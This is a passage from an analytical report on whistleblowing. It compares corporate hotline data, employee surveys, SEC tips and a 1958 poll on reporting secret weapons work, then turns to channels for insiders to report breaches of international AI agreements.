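The hotline company NAVEX has the largest collection of reports. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights 2026* (2026) draws on 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations, with about 77 million employees, received in 2025. NAVEX calculates a figure for each organisation, such as reports per 100 employees, and then takes the median, so a retailer with a million employees counts no more than a firm with a thousand.

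The table sorts organisations by the region of their headquarters. "Confirmed" means that an investigation found the report at least partly correct.

| Headquarters | Reports per 100 employees | Anonymous | Confirmed | Days to close a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.86 | 52% | 44% | 26 |
| South America | 2.85 | 62% | 41% | 34 |
| Europe | 0.77 | 62% | 44% | 51 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.83 | 64% | 45% | 51 |
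| World | 1.65 | 55% | 44% | 28 |

NAVEX's figures cover only employers that chose to buy its reporting system and received at least ten reports in the year, so they leave out companies where almost nobody speaks up. If such companies are more common in Asia than in America, the real gap in reporting is wider than the table shows. More than nine in ten of the reports went to organisations with headquarters in North America, which leaves fairly few for the other regions.

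South America has the highest figure, although most of its countries score as collectivist and hierarchical on Hofstede's scales, which would usually predict the least reporting. NAVEX warns that it has few South American clients, so a handful of unusual ones could distort the median, but it also notes that the region has consistently come first.

The low figures for Europe and Asia-Pacific partly reflect how companies keep records. Some log only what arrives by telephone or web form, while others also log what employees tell a manager or the personnel department. According to NAVEX's *Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026), European organisations that logged only telephone and web reports had a median of 0.50 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.95 for those that logged everything. That difference is about seven times the gap between Europe and Asia-Pacific.

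NAVEX explains Europe's low reporting rate mainly by law and Japan's by culture. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing and Compliance in Europe* (2026), which leaves out the UK, points out that Britain, the United States and Canada have had whistleblowing laws for much longer than the European Union. Mitsuya (2026), who manages NAVEX's business in Japan, puts the country's rate at 0.63 reports per 100 employees, not far below Europe's. But Japan's whistleblower law took effect in 2006, well before the EU's directive, so if the age of the law were decisive, Japan should have a higher rate than Europe. It is also unclear why Japan's slightly lower rate needs a cultural explanation if Europe's does not.

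Changes over time support the legal explanation, at least in Europe. The European median rose from 0.53 reports per 100 employees in 2022 to 0.77 in 2025, an increase of 45 per cent, while the North American median rose by 13 per cent. In those years EU states were extending the duty to have an internal channel to smaller companies. But NAVEX's client list changes from year to year, so some of the increase may come from new clients rather than from employees becoming more willing to report.

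### Where the reporter works and where the employer is based

The figures on anonymity depend on how NAVEX sorts the reports.

| Median share of anonymous reports | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|
| By the employer's headquarters | 62% | 52% |
| By where the report came from | 50% | 55% |

The top row sorts reports by where the employer is based, and the bottom row sorts them by where the reporter works. A report from a woman in Lyon who works for a Chicago company therefore counts as North American in the top row and European in the bottom row. Europe's share of anonymous reports is much higher than North America's when reports are sorted by employer, but it is the lowest of any region when they are sorted by where people work.

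The bottom row is the better test if employees' willingness to give their names depends mostly on the culture they live in, and the top row is better if it depends more on their employer's habits. In the bottom row, Europeans are the most willing to give their names. NAVEX suspects a mismatch between what European organisations do to encourage reporting and how European workers behave. American companies may have had longer to persuade their staff, including those in Europe, that it is safe to give their names.

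The bottom row is less reliable than it looks, though. An organisation needs ten reports in total to be in the data, but it may have only one or two from Europe. If it has only one, its European share of anonymous reports can only be 0 or 100 per cent. Many such organisations could shift the median for reasons unrelated to European attitudes.

Record-keeping can also distort these shares. Two companies whose employees behave identically could record different shares of anonymous reports. Suppose that in each company, 100 people use the web form, 70 of them anonymously, and another 70 talk to a manager face to face. If one company logs only the web form, 70 per cent of its recorded reports will be anonymous, while the share will be 41 per cent (70 out of 170) if the other logs everything. In North America, 42 per cent of the reports that organisations log come from sources other than telephone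 and web, compared with 27 per cent in Europe and 29 per cent in Asia-Pacific. This difference would make North American employees look more willing to give their names even if they were not.

The Asia-Pacific region has a higher share of anonymous reports than Europe or North America, whichever way NAVEX sorts them. This fits the survey in which South Korean students leaned towards anonymity, although NAVEX's region also includes Australia and the Middle East. For Japan, survey answers can be compared more closely with actual reports. According to Mitsuya, about 64 per cent of reports there are anonymous, nine percentage points above the world figure. In the Consumer Affairs Agency's survey, a similar share of people willing to report said they wanted anonymity.

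Anonymous reporting is common in all of NAVEX's regions, and its share of reports varies only from 52 to 64 per cent. A company that opens a hotline in any of them should therefore expect about half of its reports, or somewhat more, to be anonymous. Safecall (2026), a British competitor, found a similar share in its own cases, at 56 per cent.

In a typical organisation, the employer confirms roughly a third of anonymous reports, compared with roughly half of signed ones. This may be because anonymous reporters are wrong more often, or because investigators find it harder to check a story when they cannot question the source. In the median organisation, the reporter returned to the system in only 31 per cent of anonymous cases. Germany's federal office had the same problem with people who never returned to read its questions.

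### What employees say they did, and whom they told

A hotline receives only a small part of what people report at work. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American research organisation partly funded by companies, surveys employees directly. For ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023), a polling firm used online panels between August 2022 and January 2023 to ask 75,495 employees in 42 countries whether they had seen misconduct in the past year, whether they had reported it, and whether they had suffered for reporting it. The answers describe real events, but people may misremember or flatter themselves.

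In the median country, 65 per cent of employees had seen misconduct, and 72 per cent of those had reported it. Multiplying the two gives about 47 reporters for every 100 employees, nearly 30 times the median of 1.65 reports that NAVEX's clients recorded. These two rates cover different employers, but most of the gap must come from reports that employees made to their boss and that never entered a hotline's records.

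ECI's *Stat of the Week* (2022) supports this. It reports that 45 per cent of employees worldwide who had seen misconduct told their supervisor, according to ECI's 2020 survey. *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a leaflet by a Native American tribe's auditors, the EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, reproduces ECI's figures. It gives 44 per cent for supervisors, 27 per cent for other managers, 25 per cent for ethics or compliance departments and 24 per cent for human resources. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people evidently told more than one recipient. ECI did not break these figures down by country, so they cannot show whether, for example, Indians are more likely than Germans to go to a compliance officer.

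Few people first report misconduct outside their company. In a 2012 American survey of 2,100 employees at Fortune 500 companies, summarised by the law firm Davis Polk, only 1 per cent had first reported misconduct externally, while 11 per cent had contacted a hotline. This matches the preference for internal reporting among students, police officers and employees in several countries.

The most common kind of report, a conversation with a supervisor, also identifies the employee. But the students surveyed in South Korea, Turkey and Britain disapproved on balance of a man who gave his name when he reported tax fraud. Much of what employees tell their supervisors is less serious than that. People may speak openly about small matters and want anonymity for large ones, so the hotline figures may be a better guide than ECI's to how people would make a serious accusation.

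### Reporting rates in India, China, Japan and the United States

Among employees who had seen misconduct, the share who said they reported it ranged from 49 per cent in Japan to 90 per cent in India. The share was almost the same in China (63 per cent) and the United States (62 per cent).

Japanese employees' answers to ECI's survey match NAVEX's records surprisingly well. Only 40 per cent had seen misconduct, and 49 per cent of those reported it, which makes about 20 reporters per 100 employees. ECI's world figure is 47, or 2.4 times as high, and NAVEX's world figure is 2.6 times its Japanese figure. Just over half of the gap in ECI's data arises because fewer Japanese employees saw misconduct, and the rest because fewer of those who saw it reported it. So even if concern for harmony discourages Japanese workers from reporting, it probably accounts for only part of the low volume. Some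 Japanese workers might also be slower to call something misconduct, which would itself be a cultural difference.

India's lead over China matches the telephone survey by Oelrich and Erlebach, in which Indian employees were also more willing to report. But India had the highest rate of retaliation too. Of the Indian employees who reported, 74 per cent said they had suffered for it, compared with 46 per cent in the median country and 30 per cent in Brazil. It is odd that reporting is most common where retaliation is also most common. People in some countries are more inclined to answer yes to any question, which would raise both Indian figures.

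The near tie between China and the United States conflicts with the surveys by Hwang, Clark and their colleagues, who found Americans more inclined to report. Both ECI figures had fallen by about ten points in two years, from 76 per cent in China and 71 per cent in the United States. Neither country's values can have changed that much in that time, so differences of ten points between countries in this survey are weak evidence of culture.

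Other surveys produce different totals. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) reports that, among 12,000 employees surveyed in 16 countries, 64 per cent of those who knew of misconduct had raised it. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which uses 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, puts the share at half. One reason may be that the surveys asked different questions. ECI combined answers about 26 types of misconduct, so someone who saw several and mentioned one to a manager may have counted as a reporter. The Institute found that 25 per cent of employees knew of illegal or unethical conduct, compared with ECI's 65 per cent.

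In the Institute's survey, 34 per cent also named fear of losing their job as a deterrent, and the same share named doubt that the organisation would act. An anonymous channel can help with the fear of job loss, but not with doubt about whether the organisation would act.

### How the SEC pays for tips

The SEC's whistleblower programme offers a rare record of who takes complaints to another country's authorities, which neither hotlines nor ECI's survey shows. The US Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. People of any nationality can send tips, and they need not work for the company they accuse. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the main rules.

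The SEC must pay a reward of between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected when a tip leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties. The information must be original, which includes a person's own analysis as well as inside knowledge, and the person must offer it before the SEC asks. Once the case ends, the SEC publishes a notice, the whistleblower claims a reward, and the SEC decides whether to pay and how much.

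The SEC can raise the percentage for several reasons, such as when a whistleblower helps investigators understand complicated transactions. It may also pay more for information about violations that took place partly abroad, because its staff find these harder to detect. It does not require people to report internally first, but may pay them more if they did. It can pay less to people who delayed reporting without good reason or took part in the wrongdoing. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it cut eight rewards for delay and four for involvement.

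The Dodd-Frank Act lets a whistleblower remain anonymous and still claim a reward if a lawyer files the tip for her. Her anonymity then depends on the lawyer, as in Korean proxy reporting, and she must reveal her identity to the SEC before it pays her.

The rewards can be enormous, but few people get one:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All tips | about 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
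| Tips from everyone else | under 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| People who received an award | 47 | 48 |
| Total awarded | over $255 million | over $60 million |

The 2024 total for tips comes from the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and the awards for that year come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Two prolific senders accounted for more than half of all tips in 2024 and well over a third in 2025. The number of tips rose by 8 per cent between the two years, or by roughly a third or more if those two senders are excluded. Arnold & Porter judged in *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024) that tips from around the world had probably peaked, which turned out to be wrong.

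The awards do not show what share of tips succeed, because a case can take years and most of the people paid in 2025 had written to the SEC long before. The SEC also refused awards to 275 people that year. One whistleblower saved investigators a good deal of time but received no money, because the SEC had collected nothing from the wrongdoer when it closed the claim.

*SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, published by the advocacy outlet Whistleblower Network News, warns that smaller awards will discourage people abroad from reporting. That may happen, but two years of figures are too few to show it. About $98 million of the 2024 total went to two people, and people who reported to the SEC early in fiscal 2025 could not have known how much less it would award that year.

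### Tips by country

Most tips to the SEC come from inside the United States. The SEC names Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China as the largest foreign sources in fiscal 2025 but does not give numbers for each, so exact rates per million inhabitants cannot be calculated. Each of the five must have sent at least as many tips as India, which is not on the list. All but China have far fewer people than India and therefore sent more tips per inhabitant.

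| Country | Population (millions, approximate) | Tips per million inhabitants compared with India |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 41 | at least 35 times as many |
| Italy | 59 | at least 24 times as many |
| United Kingdom | 69 | at least 21 times as many |
| Germany | 84 | at least 17 times as many |
| China | 1,410 | at least about as many |
| India | 1,450 | – |

The difference between Canada and India in tips per inhabitant does not show that Canadians are dozens of times more willing to inform a foreign regulator. Most Indians have nothing to tell the SEC, because they do not work for a company that American securities law covers. Suppose that a million people in each of two countries work for such companies, and that each group sends 100 tips. If the first country has 40 million inhabitants and the second 1.4 billion, the first sends 2.5 tips per million inhabitants and the second 0.07,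 even though employees who could report something are equally willing to do so in both countries.

A fair comparison would divide each country's tips by its number of employees at companies under American jurisdiction, but the SEC does not publish that number. Canada probably has many such employees for its size, since it borders the United States and many of its companies also trade on American exchanges. The comparison would still be imperfect, because investors and other outsiders can send tips too. Language and the number of lawyers who know the programme also affect how many tips a country sends.

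A single persistent person could also distort the ranking. The SEC does not say where its two prolific senders live. If either lives in one of the five countries, thousands of that country's tips might come from that person.

The ranking fits the surveys poorly. British students approved less of external reporting than South Korean or Turkish students did, yet Britain is among the largest foreign sources of tips and the other two countries are not. In the telephone survey, Indian employees named an external agency more often than Chinese employees did, yet China is on the SEC's list and India is not. London's large financial industry and the many Chinese companies with shares on American exchanges could explain both results without reference to attitudes. Germany's place on the list is slightly more informative. German politicians had attacked a website for anonymous tips to their own tax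 offices, but people in Germany still sent tips to the American regulator.

Like the surveys, the records show a preference for internal reporting. About 54,000 of the reports to NAVEX's clients in 2025, or 2.3 per cent, concerned accounting, auditing or financial reporting. The SEC received about 3,000 tips about company disclosures and finances, if the percentages it publishes apply to all 27,000 tips. The true ratio of internal to external reports is likely to be higher, since NAVEX's clients are only some of the world's employers. Many of the people who wrote to the SEC may also have told their employer first.

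### Going to another state's authority

The foreign tips show that some people will complain to a foreign government, even one that is a rival of their own. The tips from China matter most for an AI treaty, because a treaty body would have to attract information from countries whose governments distrust one another. The SEC has managed this to some extent. It promises money and lets people stay anonymous. It can also punish the companies it hears about, which gives people a reason to think that a tip will achieve something. The totals don't show which of these attractions matters most.

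The tips are weaker evidence about what insiders do. The SEC records where a tip came from but not the sender's nationality or job, so a tip from Shanghai could come from an American living there or from an investor who lost money. The most common complaints in 2025 were about market manipulation (28 per cent) and fraudulent investment offers (27 per cent), which members of the public can often spot. Only 11 per cent were about company disclosures and finances, which an employee would usually know more about than anyone outside the company.

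They are even weaker as evidence about betraying a state, because company fraud is rarely a state secret. A bank clerk in Frankfurt who reports false accounts to the SEC is accusing her employer, and her government may be glad to see the bank punished. The engineer could not expect her government to welcome her report, and her family and neighbours might not forgive her, even if they would forgive the clerk.

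One small category in the hotline data, "global trade", is closer to her subject. It covers imports, exports and sanctions, and so includes some rules that states make for security reasons. It accounted for 0.08 per cent of reports in 2025, or about 1,900. According to NAVEX, employers confirmed 56 per cent of those they investigated, a higher share than for reports in general. So some employees notice breaches of such rules and are often right about them. But they were reporting to their own employer, and usually about a company breaking its government's rules, not about a government failing to keep its own promise.

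## The 1958 six-country poll on reporting to a world disarmament inspectorate

In March 1958 interviewers in six countries asked people whether they would tell an international inspectorate that somebody in their own country was secretly making nuclear weapons. That situation is much closer to the engineer's position than fraud at work is. The Japanese were the most willing to report and the British the least, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if collectivists protect their group from outsiders.

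William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, designed the poll for a study of whether inspectors could enforce a disarmament treaty. Melman (1958) published the results in *Inspection for Disarmament*, together with his own proposal for "inspection by the people".

### Inspection by the people

The proposal was meant to make up for the weaknesses of ordinary inspection. Inspectors can find a large factory, but they have little chance of finding missiles that are already well hidden, or guidance systems built from ordinary radio parts. A government that cheats still needs people, though, and a single defector could reveal the whole project. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate one of the world's largest countries, would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years of work.

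He therefore wanted the treaty to require citizens to report violations to the inspectorate. The inspectorate would get radio and television time and newspaper space to explain the treaty and list suspicious signs, such as a workshop making parts to the precision that missile gyroscopes need. It would automatically protect anyone who reported, if necessary by helping them leave the country.

Lewis Bohn independently arrived at much the same idea, according to *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971), a law journal article that reassessed the idea. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes a related approach, looking for violations "in people, not in places".

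The idea depends on how many people know the secret. If *n* people know it and each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is 1 per cent. A secret shared by 1,000 people will almost certainly be reported, but if only twelve people could have seen the engineer's cluster records, the chance is about 11 per cent. The real chances are probably lower, because colleagues influence one another and governments choose people they trust for secret work.

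Portnoy similarly argues that if a treaty let each side keep more than 1,000 missiles, a government would need thousands of helpers to build enough extra ones to matter. A few scientists and politicians could break a total ban on nuclear weapons by assembling three or four bombs small enough for suitcases. Helpers can also report a violation only if they understand what they are making, and Melman notes that American factory workers often did not know what their products were for.

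### The questions and the answers

The polling organisation founded by George Gallup and its foreign affiliates interviewed people face to face. In Japan the newspaper *Yomiuri* did the interviewing. Evan asked three questions about disarmament:

- Would they favour or oppose a worldwide organisation that carried out regular inspections to make sure no nation was making nuclear bombs or missiles, Russia and the United States included?
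- If it existed, would they favour or oppose "making it each person's duty to report" any secret attempt to make these weapons?
- If they themselves knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons, would they report it to the organisation's office in that country?

| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
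|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

With samples this small, Japan's three-point lead over the United States could easily be chance, but its 33-point lead over Britain could not. Nationality accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in whether people said they would report. That is more than it did for the South Korean, Turkish and British students' views on external reporting, but most of the variation was still among people in the same country.

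Some of the samples were also unrepresentative. In Japan, 43 per cent of respondents were college graduates. That probably did not inflate the Japanese figure, because manual workers were more willing to report (92 per cent) than other workers (81 per cent). But there were only 47 manual workers, and more than half of them were fishermen, who Evan thought might be especially aware of fallout from nuclear tests. The Indian sample came from electoral registers in two states and Delhi, and only 61 of the 250 respondents were women. In that sample, 69 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women said they would report, so equal numbers of each would have given about 57 per cent instead of 63.

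The pollsters did not ask whether people would give their names, so a respondent who said they would report might have been imagining an unsigned letter or a visit to the office.

### Collectivism, fear of war and respect for the law

The Japanese were the most willing to report, and the Indians were level with the French. If collectivism discouraged reporting, Japan and India should have come last, because Hofstede placed them much nearer the collectivist end than Britain and the United States, which had two of the highest individualism scores in the world. The British and Americans differed by 30 points in their willingness to report, although their individualism scores are almost the same.

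A defender of the theory could reply that collectivists take duties seriously, and that interviewers had just described reporting as a possible duty. If so, collectivism could lead people either to report or to stay silent, and a country's score would not help a treaty body predict which they would do.

Evan attributed the differences mainly to the countries' experience of war. Japan and West Germany had lost the Second World War, and the Japanese remembered Hiroshima. Britain had won and had its own nuclear weapons, which may have made its people feel safer. Evan also asked respondents how worried they were about nuclear war. The Japanese were most often "very worried", followed by the Indians, French, West Germans, British and Americans.

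This order resembles the ranking of countries by the share who answered yes to all three questions (a rank correlation of 0.77), but with six countries a match that close would happen by chance about one time in ten. Worry is also only weakly related to willingness to report (a correlation of about 0.2), because the Americans worried least but were second most willing.

In all six countries, people who worried more about war were more willing to report. Comparing people within a country gives better evidence than comparing countries because it avoids the ecological fallacy, but worry may still not be the cause. Someone who follows the news closely could be both more anxious and more inclined to act.

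Evan explained the American results differently. He had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, and it did in Britain, France, West Germany and India. In the United States it rose at each step. Some Americans who opposed the inspectorate said the Russians could not be trusted, while those who said they would report often talked about obeying the law. Respondents elsewhere mentioned the law much less. Some Americans may therefore have seen reporting as obeying the law, which had little to do with loyalty to an international body. If so, a treaty that made reporting a legal duty might persuade people who dislike the treaty body to report. But the poll cannot confirm this, because everyone heard the question about a duty before saying whether they would report.

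### Who "someone" was

The most damaging criticism of the poll concerns the word "someone". Portnoy points out that we cannot tell how many respondents thought it might include their own government or a person acting on its orders. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang or a foreign agent would have found the question easy, since reporting them is much like calling the police, whereas the engineer would be reporting her own government.

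Evan knew that a duty to report could mean informing on "a friend, a neighbor, or his own government", but his question did not separate the three. He also put it to two small groups in New York whose views he expected to differ. Of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 84 per cent said they would report, compared with 59 per cent of 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. Evan concluded that many people were probably not thinking about putting loyalty to the world above loyalty to the nation. The Legion's answers also support Portnoy's criticism, because it is hard to believe that most of these veterans meant they would inform on the American government.

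The ambiguity may also have affected the order of the countries. Of the six, only the United States and Britain had nuclear weapons in 1958. To a Japanese respondent, a secret bomb project would have been a sharp break with national policy and easy to condemn. A British respondent may have been thinking of a programme the government openly defended. The poll cannot show how much this contributed to the 33-point gap.

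The answers may not have been firm either. In Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool argues that most people have no experience of arms control, so they reason from familiar situations and take cues from national leaders. Willingness to report could therefore fall quickly if a president called the inspectors spies.

Melman did not expect everyone who favoured the scheme to act on it, but he thought that even half of them would be a great help to the inspectors. Half is probably still too high, because Kölbel's review found that only a small minority of insiders report outside their organisation, and most of them were not accusing a state.

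### Scientists and engineers

Scientists and engineers, the people most likely to recognise a violation, were also more willing to report one. Across the six countries, 84 per cent of them said they would, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. Evan suggested that this was because scientists and engineers understood the weapons better and science had accustomed them to working across borders.

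But the poll included only 51 scientists and engineers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 72 to 92 per cent. The comparison also mixes countries, and Evan gave no national breakdown for the 51. If most of them were American, they should be compared with other Americans. Among Americans in non-manual jobs, 83 per cent said they would report, almost the same as the scientists and engineers. Nationality may therefore partly explain why the scientists and engineers seemed so willing to report.

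### The countries nobody could poll

The six countries were all democracies outside the Soviet bloc, which a disarmament treaty would most need to cover. Melman had no comparable data for the bloc and doubted a poll there would mean much, because polling depends on people being free to hold their own political opinions and to criticise the government without serious reprisal. He thought people in the Soviet Union had this freedom to a limited degree at best. If that did not change, inspectors there would have to manage almost entirely without the public's help, though he hoped repeated invitations might gradually make people more willing to report.

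Portnoy was more optimistic. He saw no reason to assume that Soviet citizens, especially scientists, would be less favourable than people elsewhere, and he cited writers who thought an autocracy might produce more informants than a democracy. He also mentioned the Soviet tradition of involving ordinary people in law enforcement. This is weak support, because those citizens helped the state police their neighbours, whereas "inspection by the people" would have involved reporting the state to foreigners.

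In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would agree to turn whole populations into an inspection force that reported violations to an international agency. According to the *New York Times*, which Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev accepted the idea and said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". He risked nothing by promising this, since nobody had given him a draft, and his answer is poor evidence that he would have let Soviet engineers write to inspectors. But it does suggest that a government may find it awkward to reject such a scheme in public. Portnoy thought the only reliable way to learn what governments would accept was to propose it to them.

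The one later survey Portnoy mentions was done in Norway in 1964. He reports that an overwhelming share of Norwegians favoured inspection by the people and said they would take part, but he gives no percentages. The peace researcher Johan Galtung wrote up the results in "Popular Inspection of Disarmament Processes", which is included in *Essays in Peace Research*. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so Norwegians, like the Japanese, could support the idea without picturing themselves exposing an existing national programme.

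### Post, telephones and walk-in offices

People willing to report would still need a safe way to do it. The proposals of the 1950s and 1960s differ a good deal in how well they would hide the identity of the person reporting, and recent plans for AI agreements have revived some of them.

Melman favoured the ordinary post. The inspectorate would publish an address in the capital and constantly send itself letters and parcels from all over the country. If any went missing or arrived opened, it would know somebody was interfering. The method can catch even fairly light censorship. If the government stops one letter in ten at random and the inspectorate posts 50 test letters, the chance that all 50 arrive is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent.

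This works only if the censors cannot tell a test letter from a real one. They might stop only the post from towns with weapons laboratories, so the inspectorate would have to send many of its tests from those towns. Test mail reveals tampering but not surveillance, such as a policeman watching a postbox.

Bohn suggested telephone offices throughout each country, which people could call anonymously even if the government tapped the lines. Unlike an unsigned letter, a call would let the inspectorate ask questions, though a listener might recognise the caller's voice. Galtung wanted engineers to design a small radio that every household could use to contact the inspectorate. A government with direction-finding equipment might be able to trace the signal.

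Others proposed that the inspectorate regularly interview leading scientists and engineers. These interviews could not be anonymous, but they would give an informant some cover, because attending a compulsory meeting does not draw attention. However, the government would know who was going to be interviewed and could tell them what to say or keep them away from secret work.

The physicist Leo Szilard suggested offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Bringing the family would prevent the government from punishing them in his place. Rotblat (1993) adds in *Societal Verification* that Szilard wanted the accused government to pay the informant a million dollars, tax-free, to be returned if the information proved false. However, police could watch the building and stop informants before they got inside.

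Portnoy doubted that anyone could deliver a reward or protect an informant's right to travel if the government was hostile. He also thought the telephone offices, radios, interviews and walk-in offices intruded on national sovereignty more than governments would probably accept, so he preferred tested mail. Relying on mail makes a treaty easier to sign, but it leaves the informant in her own country, where the government she has accused can reach her.

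Bohn's solution was to require every member state to pass and publicise a law making it a crime to break the treaty or to hide a violation from the inspectorate. Portnoy replied that people who receive contradictory instructions from their government usually do nothing. For example, the law would require an engineer to report a violation, while a superior who could dismiss her the next day told her to keep quiet.

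### Sorting true reports from false ones

A treaty body that invites reports from whole populations may receive far more than it can investigate. Some will be honest mistakes, and a government that is cheating could send false ones to distract the inspectors. A series of false alarms could also cause enough crises to make the treaty collapse. According to Portnoy, several supporters of public reporting had noticed these problems, but none had tried to solve them.

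Portnoy took the European Commission on Human Rights as a model. Since 1953 it had received more than 4,600 applications from people complaining about their governments, and it had rejected about 95 per cent without asking the governments to comment. Only about 18 cases had reached the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights. An international body can therefore screen many complaints from individuals, although his figures do not show how many of the rejected complaints were true.

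Under Portnoy's own procedure, the treaty body would first pass each report to a rival of the accused state. The rival would compare the report with satellite photographs and information from its spies. If the rival was still concerned, the accused state would have to explain itself, with documents or an on-site inspection if necessary. If it could not explain or correct the violation, it would face sanctions.

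The advantage is that the rival already has the means to check. But an insider who thought she was writing to a neutral inspectorate would be supplying a foreign intelligence service, which is what her government would accuse her of. The rival might also dismiss a true report to protect a source, or exaggerate a weak one for political gain. Portnoy replied that states which had freely joined a treaty would want to preserve it and so would not make unreasonable demands. He accepted that international politics is often less logical, and recommended using the people's reports only to supplement other inspections until governments trusted the procedure.

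He wanted to try it first with a ban on missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads, which the United States had begun to deploy. A satellite could photograph such a missile but not show how many warheads it carried. Inspectors would have a similar difficulty with the engineer's discovery, because a photograph of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

### Rotblat's "citizen's reporting"

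Interest in the idea faded as the Cold War intensified. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, revived it in 1993 because he thought the end of the Cold War had made a complete ban possible. Technical inspection might detect 90 to 95 per cent of violations. He considered that adequate for other weapons, but under a complete nuclear ban a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He thought "citizen's reporting" would help to catch the violations that inspection missed, and that both the treaty and national law should make it a right and a civic duty.

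Rotblat relied on the 1958 poll to show that enough people would report. He wrote that the samples matched each country's population by age and sex, and that men and women answered alike. Evan's figures contradict both claims, most clearly in India, where women were badly under-represented and much less willing than men to report.

Rotblat was also stricter about anonymity than Melman or Bohn. To deter hoaxes, he would have disregarded every anonymous report, investigated each reporter's good faith before acting, and perhaps punished deliberate lies. He was wary of large rewards because they might encourage false reports. His rule on anonymity would exclude many reports, since company hotlines and Germany's federal office receive so many of theirs anonymously. It might not stop the most dangerous hoaxes either, because a government trying to discredit the system could send a false witness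 with a real name and a convincing career.

For non-democratic states, Rotblat relied on the terms of treaty membership. A country such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq could join and accept monitoring offices on its territory, or stay out and face sanctions. He expected that a few genuine reports to these offices would be enough to start an investigation. But an office would not by itself protect the people who used it, and he did not explain how a citizen of a police state could reach one unseen.

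He also proposed a method that needs no informant on the secret project. Scientists' organisations would keep a register of specialists and notice when somebody changed jobs or stopped publishing. A government could respond by letting its weapons scientists publish unimportant papers, but it would have to do this for every key person for as long as the project lasted.

Rotblat saw that laws and offices would not remove what he called the "taint of disloyalty". Children do not tell on their siblings, and trade unionists shun a member who exposes unfair practices. He argued that people can belong to larger groups without giving up smaller ones, as they already do with family, profession and country, and that they could learn to feel loyal to mankind as well. On this view, someone with strong group loyalty might still report to a treaty body, depending on which group she thinks is in danger.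 This may partly explain why worry about nuclear war was associated with willingness to report in all six countries.

He suggested repeating the poll in the former Soviet Union and in countries that wanted nuclear weapons. A new version would also need to replace "someone" with "your government" and ask whether people would sign their names.

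## Proposed and existing channels for AI insiders

Melman argued in 1958 that a government needs people's help to cheat on a treaty. Several recent proposals for AI treaties start from the same premise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Five include whistleblower protections, seven include inspections of data centres, and six include the use of satellites.

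Insiders could be most useful for reporting data centres that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips, but might miss smaller ones. But smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them, so both methods get weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

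### How many people would know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether a state is keeping an AI agreement. Three use technology built into AI chips or attached to them, and three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and spying. Much of the technology still needs research before anyone could rely on it, whereas a whistleblower programme could start fairly soon. They see the programme's unknown effectiveness as its weakness, since it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

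To gauge the numbers, they counted the contributors that developers had named for well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Suppose again that each person who knows of a breach has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports is then about 94 per cent with 287 people, 57 per cent with 85, and just under 10 per cent with ten.

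A government planning a secret run would aim for the lower end of that range. It could pick people it trusts, divide the work so that few of them understand the whole project, and replace some of them with AI systems. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any such treaty takes effect. He also cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. A handful of people could run a project that small.

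Baker and colleagues reply that people would probably still build and maintain the data centres, even if AI did all the engineering. They also suggest that a treaty could require developers to train these AI systems to refuse to help with a breach and to try to report it. A government could remove that training, but the person who removed it could become a whistleblower.

The people best placed to notice depend on the breach:

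| Breach | Some of the people who might notice |
|---|---|
| False claims about a declared model | Researchers who worked on it |
| An undeclared run in a known data centre | Researchers on the run, staff who manage the computing cluster |
| A hidden data centre | Builders, guards, maintenance staff, chip and power suppliers, finance and legal staff |

The engineer who found the undeclared run is in the second row. Many of the people in the third row do not work for an AI laboratory, so they could not use a channel open only to laboratory staff.

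### A building that staff have to visit

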